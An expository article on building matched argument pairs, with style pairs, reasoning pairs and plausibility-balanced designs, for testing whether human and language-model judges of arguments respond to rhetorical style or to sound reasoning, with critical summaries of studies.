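# Matched argument pairs for separating rhetorical style from sound reasoning in tests of argument judges

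## What matched argument pairs are meant to separate

A matched argument pair is two versions of one argument that differ in a single chosen respect. Researchers show both versions to a judge, which is a person or language model that rates an argument, accepts or rejects it, or picks the better of two. If the versions give the same reasons for the same conclusion but one sounds grander, any difference in their scores comes from the style. The difference comes from the reasoning if the versions sound alike but the conclusion follows in only one of them. Anyone who relies on a judge's verdict, such as a teacher grading essays or a company using one language model to grade another, has reason to find out whether the judge responds to style or reasoning.

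### Arguments, validity and style

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. Take an invented town whose library has several branches:

> Every branch that lost its evening hours lost visitors. Northgate lost its evening hours. So Northgate lost visitors.

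The first two sentences are the premises. The argument is valid because the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. The premises don't actually have to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example that is absurd but valid: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true. Nobody can check the facts about an invented library, so the Northgate argument can test whether a judge recognizes validity but not soundness.

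Now turn the first premise around:

> Every branch that lost visitors had lost its evening hours. Northgate lost its evening hours. So Northgate lost visitors.

This version is invalid. If Northgate and a second branch, Eastfield, both stopped opening in the evening but only Eastfield lost visitors, both premises would be true and the conclusion false. The same form of argument would prove that the Earth is a basketball, because all basketballs are round and so is the Earth. The flaw is easier to miss in the Northgate version because its conclusion is believable.

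Many everyday arguments are meant to make their conclusions probable, not to guarantee them. The valid version becomes one of these if "every branch" is changed to "nine in ten branches". Inductive strength is how probable the premises make the conclusion. Unlike validity, it can change when new information is added. If Northgate also started opening on Sundays, the "nine in ten" argument would be weaker, but the "every branch" argument would still be valid.

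Style covers the features of wording, such as tone, ornament or expressed confidence, that can vary while the premises, the conclusion and the link between them stay the same. Researchers on argument quality usually mean something broader by rhetoric. They commonly score an argument's effectiveness separately from its cogency, which is whether its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reproduces the standard definition of an effective argument as one that persuades its audience. A plainly worded argument can do that by giving good reasons, so a high effectiveness score doesn't measure style.

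### Why ratings of real arguments leave the two entangled

Suppose a researcher collects a thousand posts from a debate website and finds that the polished ones get higher marks. The judges may be rewarding polish, or they may be rewarding good reasoning, if people who reason well also tend to write well. Both explanations fit the same marks, so collecting another thousand posts would not show which is right.

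Length has the same problem, because a longer text has room for more reasons. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) used 304 debate posts that three experts had scored from 1 to 3 on fifteen aspects of quality. They trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' average scores from features of the text. For overall quality, always guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.45 points. A model using only measures of length, such as counts of characters, words and sentences, reduced the error to 0.36, marginally better than the 0.37 from a model using all eight types of feature they tried, including content, structure and sentiment. Length even helped to predict cogency, which is supposed to be about logic. Wachsmuth and Werner treat this as a bias in the collection but grant that quality may need some words, and it is unclear from the data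 how much of the effect is bias.

None of the obvious fixes quite works. One is to limit the length of each argument, but Wachsmuth and Werner note that the 36-word limit in one collection also rules out deeper reasoning.

Statistical adjustment is another way to try to separate style from reasoning. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of comments written to change someone's mind, adjusted for differences between authors and still found that longer comments were more likely to succeed, with odds ratios of 1.43 and 1.52 in two versions of the analysis. To adjust for reasoning in the same way, a researcher would need a score for each comment's reasoning. Such scores generally come from judges, and whether style sways judges is the question being tested.

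One could also ask judges to score the logic and ignore the prose. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) collected separate scores for cogency and effectiveness from trained linguists and crowd workers on 5,285 real arguments. On posts from debate forums, agreement between the two groups was only 0.14 for cogency and 0.11 for effectiveness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was higher on posts from a question-and-answer site, at 0.42 and 0.52. Three of the linguists scored the effectiveness of one post, an apparently ironic defense of censorship, at 1, 5 and 2 out of 5.

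The same difficulty applies to language models, since researchers usually test them by comparing their verdicts with people's. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 openly downloadable models pick the better of two arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality (the last being how far an argument helps to resolve a disagreement). The best model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, agreed moderately with crowd workers, scoring 0.493 on a scale that again runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model and the crowd were both responding to the argument's reasoning or to its prose.

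Deliberately changing the text helps separate style from reasoning. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a study of language models persuading one another, replaced a model's written-out thinking with filler of the same length, or with its conclusion repeated to the same length. A substantial part of the persuasive gain that had seemed to come from reasoning came from length and repetition. The content still mattered, since substituting poor or conflicting reasoning made the message much less persuasive than the original thinking did.

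### Debaters who persuade and debaters who win

An August 2026 study, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, shows why the distinction might matter in practice. Robinson, Williams and colleagues staged 192 text debates about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and nine language-model systems. Three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) each debated alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also search a database of arguments.

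Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters twice. For the subjective ranking, crowd workers read two four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker, giving 9,702 judgments. The logical ranking used the outcomes of the debates, which followed a formal protocol. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own, and a debate that ran out of time or turns was a draw.

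The nine language-model systems took the top nine places for subjective persuasiveness. In the logical ranking, humans held five of the top ten places, including first (the authors write six, but their table lists five). The two systems that the crowd found most persuasive, the GPT-4o and Grok 3 teams with the database, came 13th and 14th on logic. The student who ranked first on logic came only 15th with the crowd, and the student the crowd ranked last came 10th on logic. Still, the two rankings disagreed on the order of about 38% of all pairs of debaters, whereas two unrelated rankings would disagree on half of them on average.

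The study can't establish that smooth prose persuaded the crowd. Its logical ranking records which debater conceded, and each model-based debater had to judge for itself whether it had lost, so a model that rarely conceded could rank higher without arguing any better. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this. They also use the term "logical soundness" loosely, since the protocol did not check whether premises were true or whether conclusions followed from them. The study covers one topic, uses models that were already old when it appeared, and reports no significance tests.

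The bigger problem here is that the debaters all wrote different things. When a reader preferred a GPT-4o excerpt to a student's, the excerpt may have been more fluent, but it may also have had more evidence or a better point. Finding out which of these mattered requires keeping the argument the same and changing only the prose.

### Four versions of the Northgate argument

The two plain Northgate arguments already differ in their reasoning and in almost nothing else. Adding an ornate version of each gives four texts.

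| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | Every branch that lost its evening hours lost visitors. Northgate lost its evening hours. So Northgate lost visitors. | Every branch that lost visitors had lost its evening hours. Northgate lost its evening hours. So Northgate lost visitors. |
| **Ornate** | Let no one doubt it: every branch that lost its evening hours, every last one of them, lost visitors. And Northgate? Northgate lost its evening hours. So let it be said, and said aloud: Northgate lost visitors. | Let no one doubt it: every branch that lost visitors, every last one of them, had lost its evening hours. And Northgate? Northgate lost its evening hours. So let it be said, and said aloud: Northgate lost visitors. |

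Both ornate versions use the same ornament, which adds no claim about the library. Comparing plain valid with ornate valid, or plain invalid with ornate invalid, therefore isolates style, so each of these is called a style pair. Comparing plain valid with plain invalid, or ornate valid with ornate invalid, isolates reasoning, so each of these is called a reasoning pair.

It helps to test both a valid and an invalid argument, each in a plain and an ornate version. Ornament might make an invalid argument much more persuasive by distracting the reader from the gap in its reasoning, yet have no effect on a valid one. An experimenter who tested only valid arguments would miss this. An experiment that includes all four versions is called a crossed design, and it lets the experimenter calculate the effects of ornament and validity separately.

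In the remaining comparisons, style and validity both change at once. A plain valid argument against an ornate invalid one is a conflict pair, because a judge that relies mostly on logic should pick the valid argument and one that relies mostly on style should pick the ornate one. An ornate valid argument against a plain invalid one is much less useful, because both judges would pick the valid argument.

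Even this toy example has confounds. The ornate versions have 37 and 38 words and the plain ones 18 and 19, so a judge that simply prefers longer texts would appear to prefer ornament. The reversed premise also makes a different claim about the town, which a judge may find more or less believable for reasons unrelated to validity.

### Where the idea came from

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words that differ in one sound and mean different things. For example, "pat" and "bat" show that English uses the difference between *p* and *b* to tell words apart, because the two words otherwise sound the same.

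Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, applied similar thinking to training data for language classifiers. They paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that a negative review became positive or the reverse, and told them to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained on ordinary reviews did badly on the edited ones. One neural network of a type common at the time fell from 79.3% accuracy to 55.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the reason was that simple classifiers had learned to treat words like "horror" as signs of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. The editors had left those words in place while reversing the verdict, so the words no longer predicted the verdict once the training data included both versions.

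Their other task is closer to the Northgate case. A classifier takes a premise and a second sentence and predicts whether the premise supports the second sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Kaushik and colleagues had workers rewrite only the premise, much as the invalid Northgate argument changes the first premise and keeps the conclusion. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 90.4% on the original pairs after training on half a million examples, and 54.3% on pairs with a rewritten premise. A simpler network that was not given the premises had scored 69% on the originals, so evidently a model could label most of them correctly without assessing whether one sentence followed from the other.

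Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used such edits for testing instead of training. A contrast set is a small group of variants of one test item, which experts have edited slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. The team built contrast sets for ten existing datasets. Model performance fell on all ten, by as much as about 25 percentage points on a reading test that involves arithmetic, and by under five on a dataset about whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. Team members also tested themselves on four of the datasets, without answering items they had written, and scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, which suggests the edits did not make the items much harder for people. The models are long out of date, but the method has aged better. Gardner and colleagues cautioned that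 although failing a contrast set reveals a fault, passing one does not prove that the fault is absent, because no editor can try every nearby variant.

Reasoning pairs derive from this work, since the edit is meant to change the right answer. Style pairs are closer to adversarial examples, which Gardner and colleagues describe as almost the opposite method, because the edit changes a model's answer although the right answer stays the same. People who build adversarial examples search for edits that fool a model, whereas people who build style pairs choose a style first and then test whether it affects the judge's verdict.

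## Changing the style while keeping the reasoning

Style pairs are harder to make than the Northgate examples suggest. Someone making an argument grander or more moving often adds a detail, drops a qualification or strengthens the conclusion, so the two versions differ in their reasoning as well. Experimenters therefore need to write down what has to stay the same before they rewrite anything.

### Making a style pair

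Here is another argument about the invented library:

> Most of the branches that lost their evening hours lost visitors within a year. Westbrook will lose its evening hours in May. So Westbrook will probably lose visitors.

The first step is to list the premises, the conclusion and the link between them. The link here is an inductive step from what happened at most of the other branches to what will probably happen at Westbrook. The small words matter because "most" determines how strong the evidence is, and "probably" keeps the conclusion from going beyond it.

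The next step is to choose one feature of style to change, such as emotional intensity. If the rewrite were also more formal and more confident, nobody could tell which change had affected the judge's verdict. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a study of language models that review research papers, varied six features one at a time. Each rewriting model raised and lowered every feature, which gave 12 variants per paper. Every rewrite started from the same anonymized paper, so the changes did not accumulate.

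The rewriter, usually a language model in recent studies, then needs an instruction. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, drew on linguistic research to specify which kinds of words and phrases to change, and gave every rewrite the same rules about what to keep, including the length and structure of the text. They avoided simply naming a style and asking for an imitation because a model might produce a stereotype of the style or alter the content. An instruction for Westbrook might be: "Add or replace words to express more feeling. Keep every claim, including 'most', 'within a year' and 'probably'. Add no facts. Stay within five words of the original length."

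Suppose the model returns this:

> Heartbreakingly, most of the branches that lost their evening hours lost visitors within a year. And in May poor Westbrook will lose its evening hours. So Westbrook, sadly, will probably lose visitors.

On a second attempt it returns this:

> Branch after branch lost its evening hours, and the visitors vanished. In May the axe falls on Westbrook, where pensioners and schoolchildren gather every night. Westbrook will stand deserted.

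Now check each rewrite against the list.

| Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Most branches that lost their evening hours lost visitors | Kept | No proportion given |
| They did so within a year | Kept | Missing |
| Westbrook will lose its evening hours in May | Kept | Only implied |
| Westbrook will probably lose visitors | Kept | Now certain, and much more extreme |
| Nothing about who uses Westbrook | Nothing added | Pensioners and schoolchildren gather there every night |

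The second rewrite fails, although it is arguably better written. It is only one word longer than the original, so checking length alone would not rule it out. The worst problem is the added pensioners and schoolchildren, because a branch that is busy in the evening has more visitors to lose. A judge who preferred this version might be responding to that new reason and not to the emotion. The first rewrite isn't perfect either, since "heartbreakingly" implies that losing visitors is bad, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

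A rewrite must keep every claim and also differ in style. To check the style, the experimenter can ask a few readers which version stirs stronger feelings. Manipulation checks test whether the intended feature changed and the others did not. When a rewrite fails, the experimenter can repair it by hand, generate another or drop the argument. Dropping arguments leaves those that were easy to rewrite, and judges may treat these differently from the dropped ones.

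### How far to trust the checks

*AtomEval* (2026) automates the comparison of claims. A language model breaks the original and the rewrite into small facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers, and must preserve negations, quantifiers and numbers exactly. A program can then look for facts missing from the rewrite and facts in the rewrite that match nothing in the original. This should catch the change involving the pensioners. But the method was designed for claims that need fact-checking, so experimenters who use it on arguments should check separately that words like "so" and "because" still connect the same facts.

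A quicker method is to calculate how similar the two texts are overall. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers to sound more or less confident, and more or less like the work of a native English speaker. They compared numerical representations of each passage's meaning, and the average similarity to the original was at least 0.997 out of 1 for all four kinds of rewrite. These scores are less reassuring than they look, because between 57% and 80% of the sentences had not changed at all, and swapping "most" for "all" barely changes a score averaged over a whole paper.

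On a separate measure of factual consistency, the low-confidence rewrites scored 0.895, while the other three kinds scored between 0.963 and 0.982. Deleting the expressions of doubt and certainty raised the low-confidence score to 0.935, so those expressions accounted for part of the gap.

One sentence that the team rewrote as an illustration shows why confidence is so hard to isolate. The original gives a reason why style is difficult to study: papers written in different styles "also differ" in content and quality. In the high-confidence version they "invariably" differ, which rules out exceptions. In the low-confidence version they only "tend" to differ, and this is the reason only "in part". The team had asked for the scope of each claim to stay the same, but a strict list of claims and links would reject both versions. (Confidence can also be real information about how good the evidence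 is, which is a problem even for a perfect rewrite.)

The rewrites changed the style as intended. Low-confidence papers had 13.6 hedges (words such as "may" or "appears") per 1,000 words, against 0.8 in the high-confidence papers, and 0.7 boosters (words such as "clearly"), against 3.2. But the low-confidence papers also had a more varied vocabulary, which is an off-target change, meaning a change to something the rewrite was meant to leave alone. This difference was about a third as large as the one between the two rewrites that were supposed to differ in vocabulary.

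Human checkers can be unreliable judges of whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-technology researchers examined 282 rewritten claims and judged that 81.8% kept their meaning. They agreed that most of the rewrites were fine but disagreed about which ones had failed, so their agreement score was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

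### Turning emotion up and down in 250 debates

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) is the fullest test of this method on ordinary arguments. It uses 250 test instances, 50 from each of five datasets. The three English datasets contain debates on parliamentary bills about families and animals, debates on war and migration, and posts from an online debate site (from the same 304 posts that Wachsmuth and Werner used). The two German datasets contain parliamentary debates on war and migration, and short arguments written for research.

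Each instance began with two arguments for the same side of a question, one chosen because it seemed likely to stir emotion and the other because it did not. GPT-4o toned down the emotional argument and made the unemotional one more emotional. It was instructed to keep the same stance and a similar style and length, and the program retried up to five times if a classifier found that the emotion had not changed as intended.

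The four texts gave four pairings:

- the emotional original and the unemotional original
- the toned-down version and the unemotional original
- the emotional original and the heightened version
- the toned-down version and the heightened version

Five people, a mix of students and paid crowd workers, judged each pairing. They chose which argument was more convincing and which evoked stronger emotions, and could declare a tie on either question. They never compared an argument directly with its own rewrite.

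The first pairing was the reference, and Chen and Eger recorded whether each reader's choice changed in the other three. Suppose a reader first prefers the emotional argument but no longer does after GPT-4o has toned it down. That counts as a positive effect of emotion, because the argument became less convincing as it became less emotional. If the toned-down version instead gains on its rival, the effect is negative. If the ranking stays the same, the case is consistent. For $n$ instances, the rate for any one of these categories is

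$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{C_i}{3}$$

where $C_i$ is how many of the three altered pairings in instance $i$ fall into that category.

Human rankings stayed the same in roughly 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the three sets of parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of eight percentage points. On the debate site, it helped and hurt about equally often, at around 18% each. In the German arguments written for research, it hurt far more often than it helped, at 30% against 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics call for facts, so emotion helps less or even hurts.

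They gave the same comparisons to 11 language models. Eight had between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, and the other three were OpenAI models of undisclosed size. The models' rankings stayed the same in about 48% to 68% of cases, much like people's, but they did not change for the same arguments as people's did. No model scored above 0.49 at predicting either the human rankings or the effect of emotion on them, on a scale from 0 to 1 where guessing among three options gives about 0.33. All 11 models are now well behind the best available.

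These results reflect emotion only to the extent that the rewrites kept the content the same. Three crowd workers rated each of 50 sampled pairs for similarity of content, and the average was 4.5 out of 5. A 4 means the same claims with minor differences in content, and a 5 means identical content in a different tone. The average is good, but it still allows for small changes in content that could affect the results, and both of the examples that Chen and Eger print contain one.

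In the first, a British politician praises the public response to the war in Ukraine. The original mentions a charity that received millions in donations, while the toned-down version mentions only "financial contributions" and is about half as long (70 words against 136). The second is a German argument that sharks can get cancer. The original includes the most direct evidence possible, that scientists have already found cancer in sharks. GPT-4o's emotional version leaves this out and adds that sharks have roamed the seas for millions of years. The paper presents emotion as making the Ukraine argument more convincing and the shark argument less convincing, but readers could have reached the same verdicts because of the missing evidence.

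The emotion check also has a gap. In all five datasets, readers found the toned-down versions less emotional than the originals and the heightened versions more emotional. But among the German research arguments, toning down barely lowered the emotion score, from −0.38 to −0.46, and the supposedly unemotional originals scored higher, at 0.08. So in the dataset with the most negative effects, the emotional arguments were not very emotional to begin with.

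*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, applied the method to fallacious arguments. Eight language models added emotion to the arguments, and human annotators examined 200 of the results. The rewrites increased emotional appeal in 94% of cases and kept the fallacy in 89%. In 74% of cases, however, the annotators recognized a different emotion from the one requested, so a rewrite meant to convey fear can't be assumed to test the effect of fear.

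A rewrite can keep the same fallacy without keeping every claim. One model changed "People who don't like K-pop are racist" to "People who hate K-pop are racist", which is about fewer people. Another added a new premise, a story about visiting a haunted hotel, to support a claim about the paranormal. In the main experiment, people scored 14.5% lower at naming the fallacy in the emotional versions. Some of that drop may be due to the extra material, since one of the strategies used there adds a whole sentence.

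### What an anchor gains and costs

In a pairing such as the toned-down argument against the unemotional original, the unchanged argument is an anchor, a fixed point of comparison for both versions of the other one. Chen and Eger had good reason to use an anchor, because a reader who sees two versions of one text side by side will quickly notice that only the emotion differs, and may answer according to a belief about whether emotion ought to count. With an anchor, the reader compares two arguments that differ in many ways and is less likely to guess what the experiment is about. Comparing arguments also tends to give more reliable results than having people score each one separately.

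The main drawback is low sensitivity. If a reader strongly prefers either the anchor or both versions of the other argument, a modest change in convincingness will not alter the ranking. Rankings stayed the same in over half of cases, but emotion may still have had a small effect in many of them.

The way changes are counted also introduces a bias. Any change of ranking counts as positive if the reader first preferred the emotional argument, and as negative if the reader first preferred the unemotional one. Suppose that emotion has no effect, that readers first prefer the unemotional argument in two-thirds of cases and the emotional one in the rest, and that they switch at random 44% of the time. Then 29% of cases will be negative and 15% positive, almost exactly the split for the German research arguments. None of the four pairings is a repeat or a neutral rewording of another, so there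 is no way to tell from this design how often readers would switch even if the emotion stayed the same.

The choice of anchor matters too. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, studied a different setting, where a judge ranks language models by comparing each one's answers with those of an anchor model. They tried 22 anchors on 750 prompts. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts couldn't be used to tell which of the other models was better. Even with the most informative anchor, the judge gave the same verdict for both models being compared in about 39% of comparisons. Using the worst anchor instead of the best reduced the ranking's agreement with human preferences at least as much as using the worst of five judges instead of the best.

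Two versions of one argument are usually closer in quality than two different language models, so an anchor will probably separate them even less often. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing an anchor of medium quality, running a small trial to see how often it separates the items, and comparing items directly wherever possible. Direct comparison, however, conflicts with the reason for using an anchor, at least with human judges.

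An experimenter can avoid this conflict with language models by showing them each version in a separate session, so that they can't compare the versions and guess the purpose. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this, giving each model one version at a time and asking for a full review and a rating from 1 to 10. People remember what they have just read, so the equivalent with human judges is to give each version to a different group, which takes more readers.

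### Measuring how strong a style is

Describing a rewrite as more emotional or more boastful than the original doesn't specify how much more. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, built a numerical scale for rhetorical style in the abstracts of machine-learning papers. They gave a language model a paper's methods and results and had it write an abstract as each of 30 personas, from an "Overly Cautious Statistician" to imitations of famous researchers. Each abstract had to be within 15 words of the original's length. GPT-4o then compared abstracts of the same paper in pairs and picked the one that made the stronger, more exaggerated claims.

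A Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. It gives each persona a positive number $\pi$ for its strength and assumes that persona A beats persona B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

A persona with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. The program finds the strengths that best fit all the results, much as a chess rating system infers players' strengths from their games. Qiu and colleagues report the logarithm of each strength. Their "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" scored 0.98 and the statistician −1.84, so the judge should pick the student's abstract over the statistician's about 94% of the time.

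To score a real abstract, the judge compares it with all 30 persona versions of the same paper. An abstract that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score, so the calculation includes a mild assumption that extreme scores are unlikely. Qiu and colleagues scored 8,485 papers submitted to a leading conference between 2017 and 2025. The judge agreed with the majority of human readers on 88.4% of the 69 comparisons they checked. When the team split the personas at random into two groups of 15, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.89, so the scale doesn't depend heavily on any particular persona.

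The scores barely correlated with reviewers' ratings. But papers with bolder abstracts later received more citations, about 25 for each point on the scale after adjusting for review ratings, year and subfield. This difference can't show that the boldness caused the citations, because reviewers' ratings are only a rough measure of a paper's merit.

The scale also probably measures more than style. The judge is asked which abstract is "more overclaiming", and saying that a method works everywhere is a different conclusion from saying that it works on the problems tested. The personas also choose different facts. When Qiu and colleagues had personas write the abstract of their own paper, the PhD student gave the number of extra citations, whereas a cautious "Mid-Career Academic" left it out and added several limitations. All the versions come from the same evidence, but they are not strictly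 style pairs. The scoring method would work just as well on rewrites that had passed a check of every claim, with a judge who was asked only about the wording.

### Persuasive compared with what?

A measured effect of style also depends on which version is the baseline. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models that can interpret images. Each model judged whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was right. The image, question and answer stayed the same while the accompanying explanation varied. The plain, step-by-step and persuasive explanations were all supposed to be 80 to 100 words long, so length should not explain any difference in their effects.

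| Explanation shown with a wrong answer | Wrong answers rejected, average of 14 judges |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Plain | 29.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% |

Persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers that judges caught by 12.5 percentage points compared with no explanation, and plain explanations lowered it just as much. Without the plain explanations, the drop would have looked like an effect of persuasion. Filler did not have this effect, so the judges were misled by seeing a relevant explanation, whether plain or persuasive. They also rejected fewer correct answers when they saw an explanation (12.6% with a plain one, down from 23.3% with none), so they had become more accepting in general. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected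 more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

The study's step-by-step and persuasive arguments come closest to a style pair, because the generator wrote the persuasive version by rewriting the step-by-step reasoning, with instructions to preserve the evidence. The persuasive style made judges very slightly less likely to accept a wrong answer.

The persuasive explanations used 41 different techniques, and three language models rated how rhetorical each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with how far the techniques misled the judges. But every technique averaged below 3, and the plain explanations averaged 1.52. The result therefore covers only mild to moderate rhetoric, and heavier rhetoric might have a different effect.

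Comparing an ornate argument with a plain version of the same argument isolates the effect of the ornament, whereas comparing it with the conclusion alone, with no explanation, also measures the effect of giving reasons. But if a person wrote the plain version and a language model wrote the ornate one, the comparison also measures the effect of anything else the model changed.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues avoided this last problem by comparing high-confidence rewrites with low-confidence ones, both by the same model. But a difference between two extremes doesn't show which of them influenced the judge. The original papers had 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words, so the low-confidence versions, with 13.6 hedges, were much further from the originals than the high-confidence versions were. If reviewers favor the confident versions, they may mostly be penalizing heavy hedging. A paraphrase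 control, a neutral rewording by the same model, would supply a midpoint. A double rewrite, which changes the style and then changes it back, is another way to put both versions through the rewriter.

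## Breaking the reasoning while keeping the style

A perfect reasoning pair, in which two arguments differ only in validity, is impossible because validity depends only on the premises and the conclusion. To make a valid argument invalid, a rewriter has to change at least one of its claims, and the new claim may be more or less plausible than the old one. A perfect style pair is at least possible, because a rewriter can change the tone of an argument and leave every claim alone.

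In the Northgate pair, for example, the reversed premise is harder to believe than the original, because a branch can lose visitors for many reasons besides shorter hours, such as a leaking roof. A judge who prefers the valid version may have noticed that the other version's conclusion doesn't follow, or may just have doubted its first premise.

Changing the conclusion has the same drawback. Deleting a premise avoids adding a doubtful claim, but it makes the argument shorter, and readers may supply the premise without noticing it is missing.

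### Four arguments that balance plausibility

An experimenter can't stop plausibility from changing but can make the changes cancel out. Let H stand for "lost evening hours" and V for "lost visitors". "If H then V" means that every branch that lost its evening hours lost visitors, and "if V then H" means that every branch that lost visitors had lost its evening hours. The second premise and the conclusion are about Northgate. These pieces make four arguments:

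| First premise | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? | Score from a judge who ignores validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If H then V | H | V | Yes | 8 |
| If V then H | V | H | Yes | 5 |
| If H then V | V | H | No | 6 |
| If V then H | H | V | No | 7 |

Each first premise, each second premise and each conclusion appears once in a valid argument and once in an invalid one.

The last column shows why this helps, using scores from a hypothetical judge who ignores logic. The judge gives every argument 5 points, adds 1 if the first premise is the more believable "if H then V", and adds 2 if the conclusion is that Northgate lost visitors. In the original Northgate pair (the top and bottom rows), the valid argument scores 8 and the invalid one 7, so the judge seems to care about validity. Across all four arguments, the valid and invalid ones both average 6.5, which correctly shows that validity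 had no effect.

The same thing happens whatever the numbers are, as long as the effects simply add up. Suppose that

$$\text{score} = b + f + s + c + v$$

where $b$ is a baseline, $f$, $s$ and $c$ are the effects of the first premise, second premise and conclusion, and $v$ is a bonus that only valid arguments receive. The two valid arguments contain the same claims as the two invalid ones, in different combinations, so the averages of $f$, $s$ and $c$ are equal on both sides. Subtracting the invalid average from the valid average leaves $v$. Small differences in wording cancel too. "Had lost" appears only in "if V then H", for example, but that premise occurs once on each side.

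The balance can fail if the effects aren't additive. Suppose the judge's scale stops at 7. The top argument scores 7 instead of 8, so the valid arguments average 6 while the invalid ones still average 6.5. A judge who ignores validity would then appear to prefer invalid arguments. A judge who checks the logic only when the conclusion seems doubtful would also violate the assumption that the effects are additive.

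The wording has a subtler flaw. The second premise repeats the first phrase of the opening sentence in both valid arguments and the later phrase in both invalid ones, so a judge could pick out the valid arguments without understanding them. The fix is to write each argument a second time with the phrases of the opening sentence in the opposite order but its meaning unchanged, so that "if H then V" becomes "A branch lost visitors if it lost its evening hours." Across the resulting eight arguments, the order of the phrases no longer predicts validity.

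The library set illustrates the principle, but not every topic will fit it. All four arguments have to sound like something a person might say, which is hard when the first premise makes sense in only one direction.

### How much plausibility affects judges

This balancing is necessary because judges can't reliably ignore plausibility when asked about validity. Psychologists reported in 1983 that people often accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. Most research on this effect uses syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments, usually about categories. For example, "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk" is valid even though its conclusion is false. The conclusion of "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is true, but the argument is invalid because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

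Both examples appear in Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, which tested how well 14 language models judged the validity of 160 syllogisms. Syllogisms were congruent when validity and believability matched (valid with a believable conclusion, or invalid with an unbelievable one) and incongruent when they conflicted. On average, the models' accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher on the congruent syllogisms. The gap was under 2 points for the four most accurate models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6) but reached 46.9 points for a Llama model with three billion parameters.

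The average probably overstates the effect of plausibility, because the two groups were not balanced for validity. Half of the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Poddar and colleagues counted these as unbelievable, although their conclusions are neither believable nor unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 congruent syllogisms were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 incongruent ones. A model that always answered "invalid" would therefore get 78% of the congruent syllogisms right and 26% of the incongruent ones, a gap of 52 points unrelated to plausibility.

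The small Llama came close to doing this, since it accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. The only two models with negative gaps, of −7.9 and −13.7 points, instead accepted too many arguments. The acceptance rates that Poddar and colleagues report allow an estimate of the gap each model would show if it had the same overall tendency to accept or reject arguments but ignored plausibility. These estimates average about 7 points, so only about 4 of the 10.8 points are left to attribute to plausibility itself.

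Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a measure that avoids this problem. They built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic, with equal numbers of true and false conclusions. They then compared plausible with implausible arguments separately among the valid and the invalid ones:

$$\text{content effect} = \frac{(A_{\text{valid, plausible}} - A_{\text{valid, implausible}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, implausible}} - A_{\text{invalid, plausible}})}{2}$$

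Here $A$ is the model's accuracy on each group, from 0 to 1. A model that always answers "invalid" scores 0 on both valid groups and 1 on both invalid groups, so its content effect is 0. A model whose answers depend entirely on plausibility has a content effect of 1.

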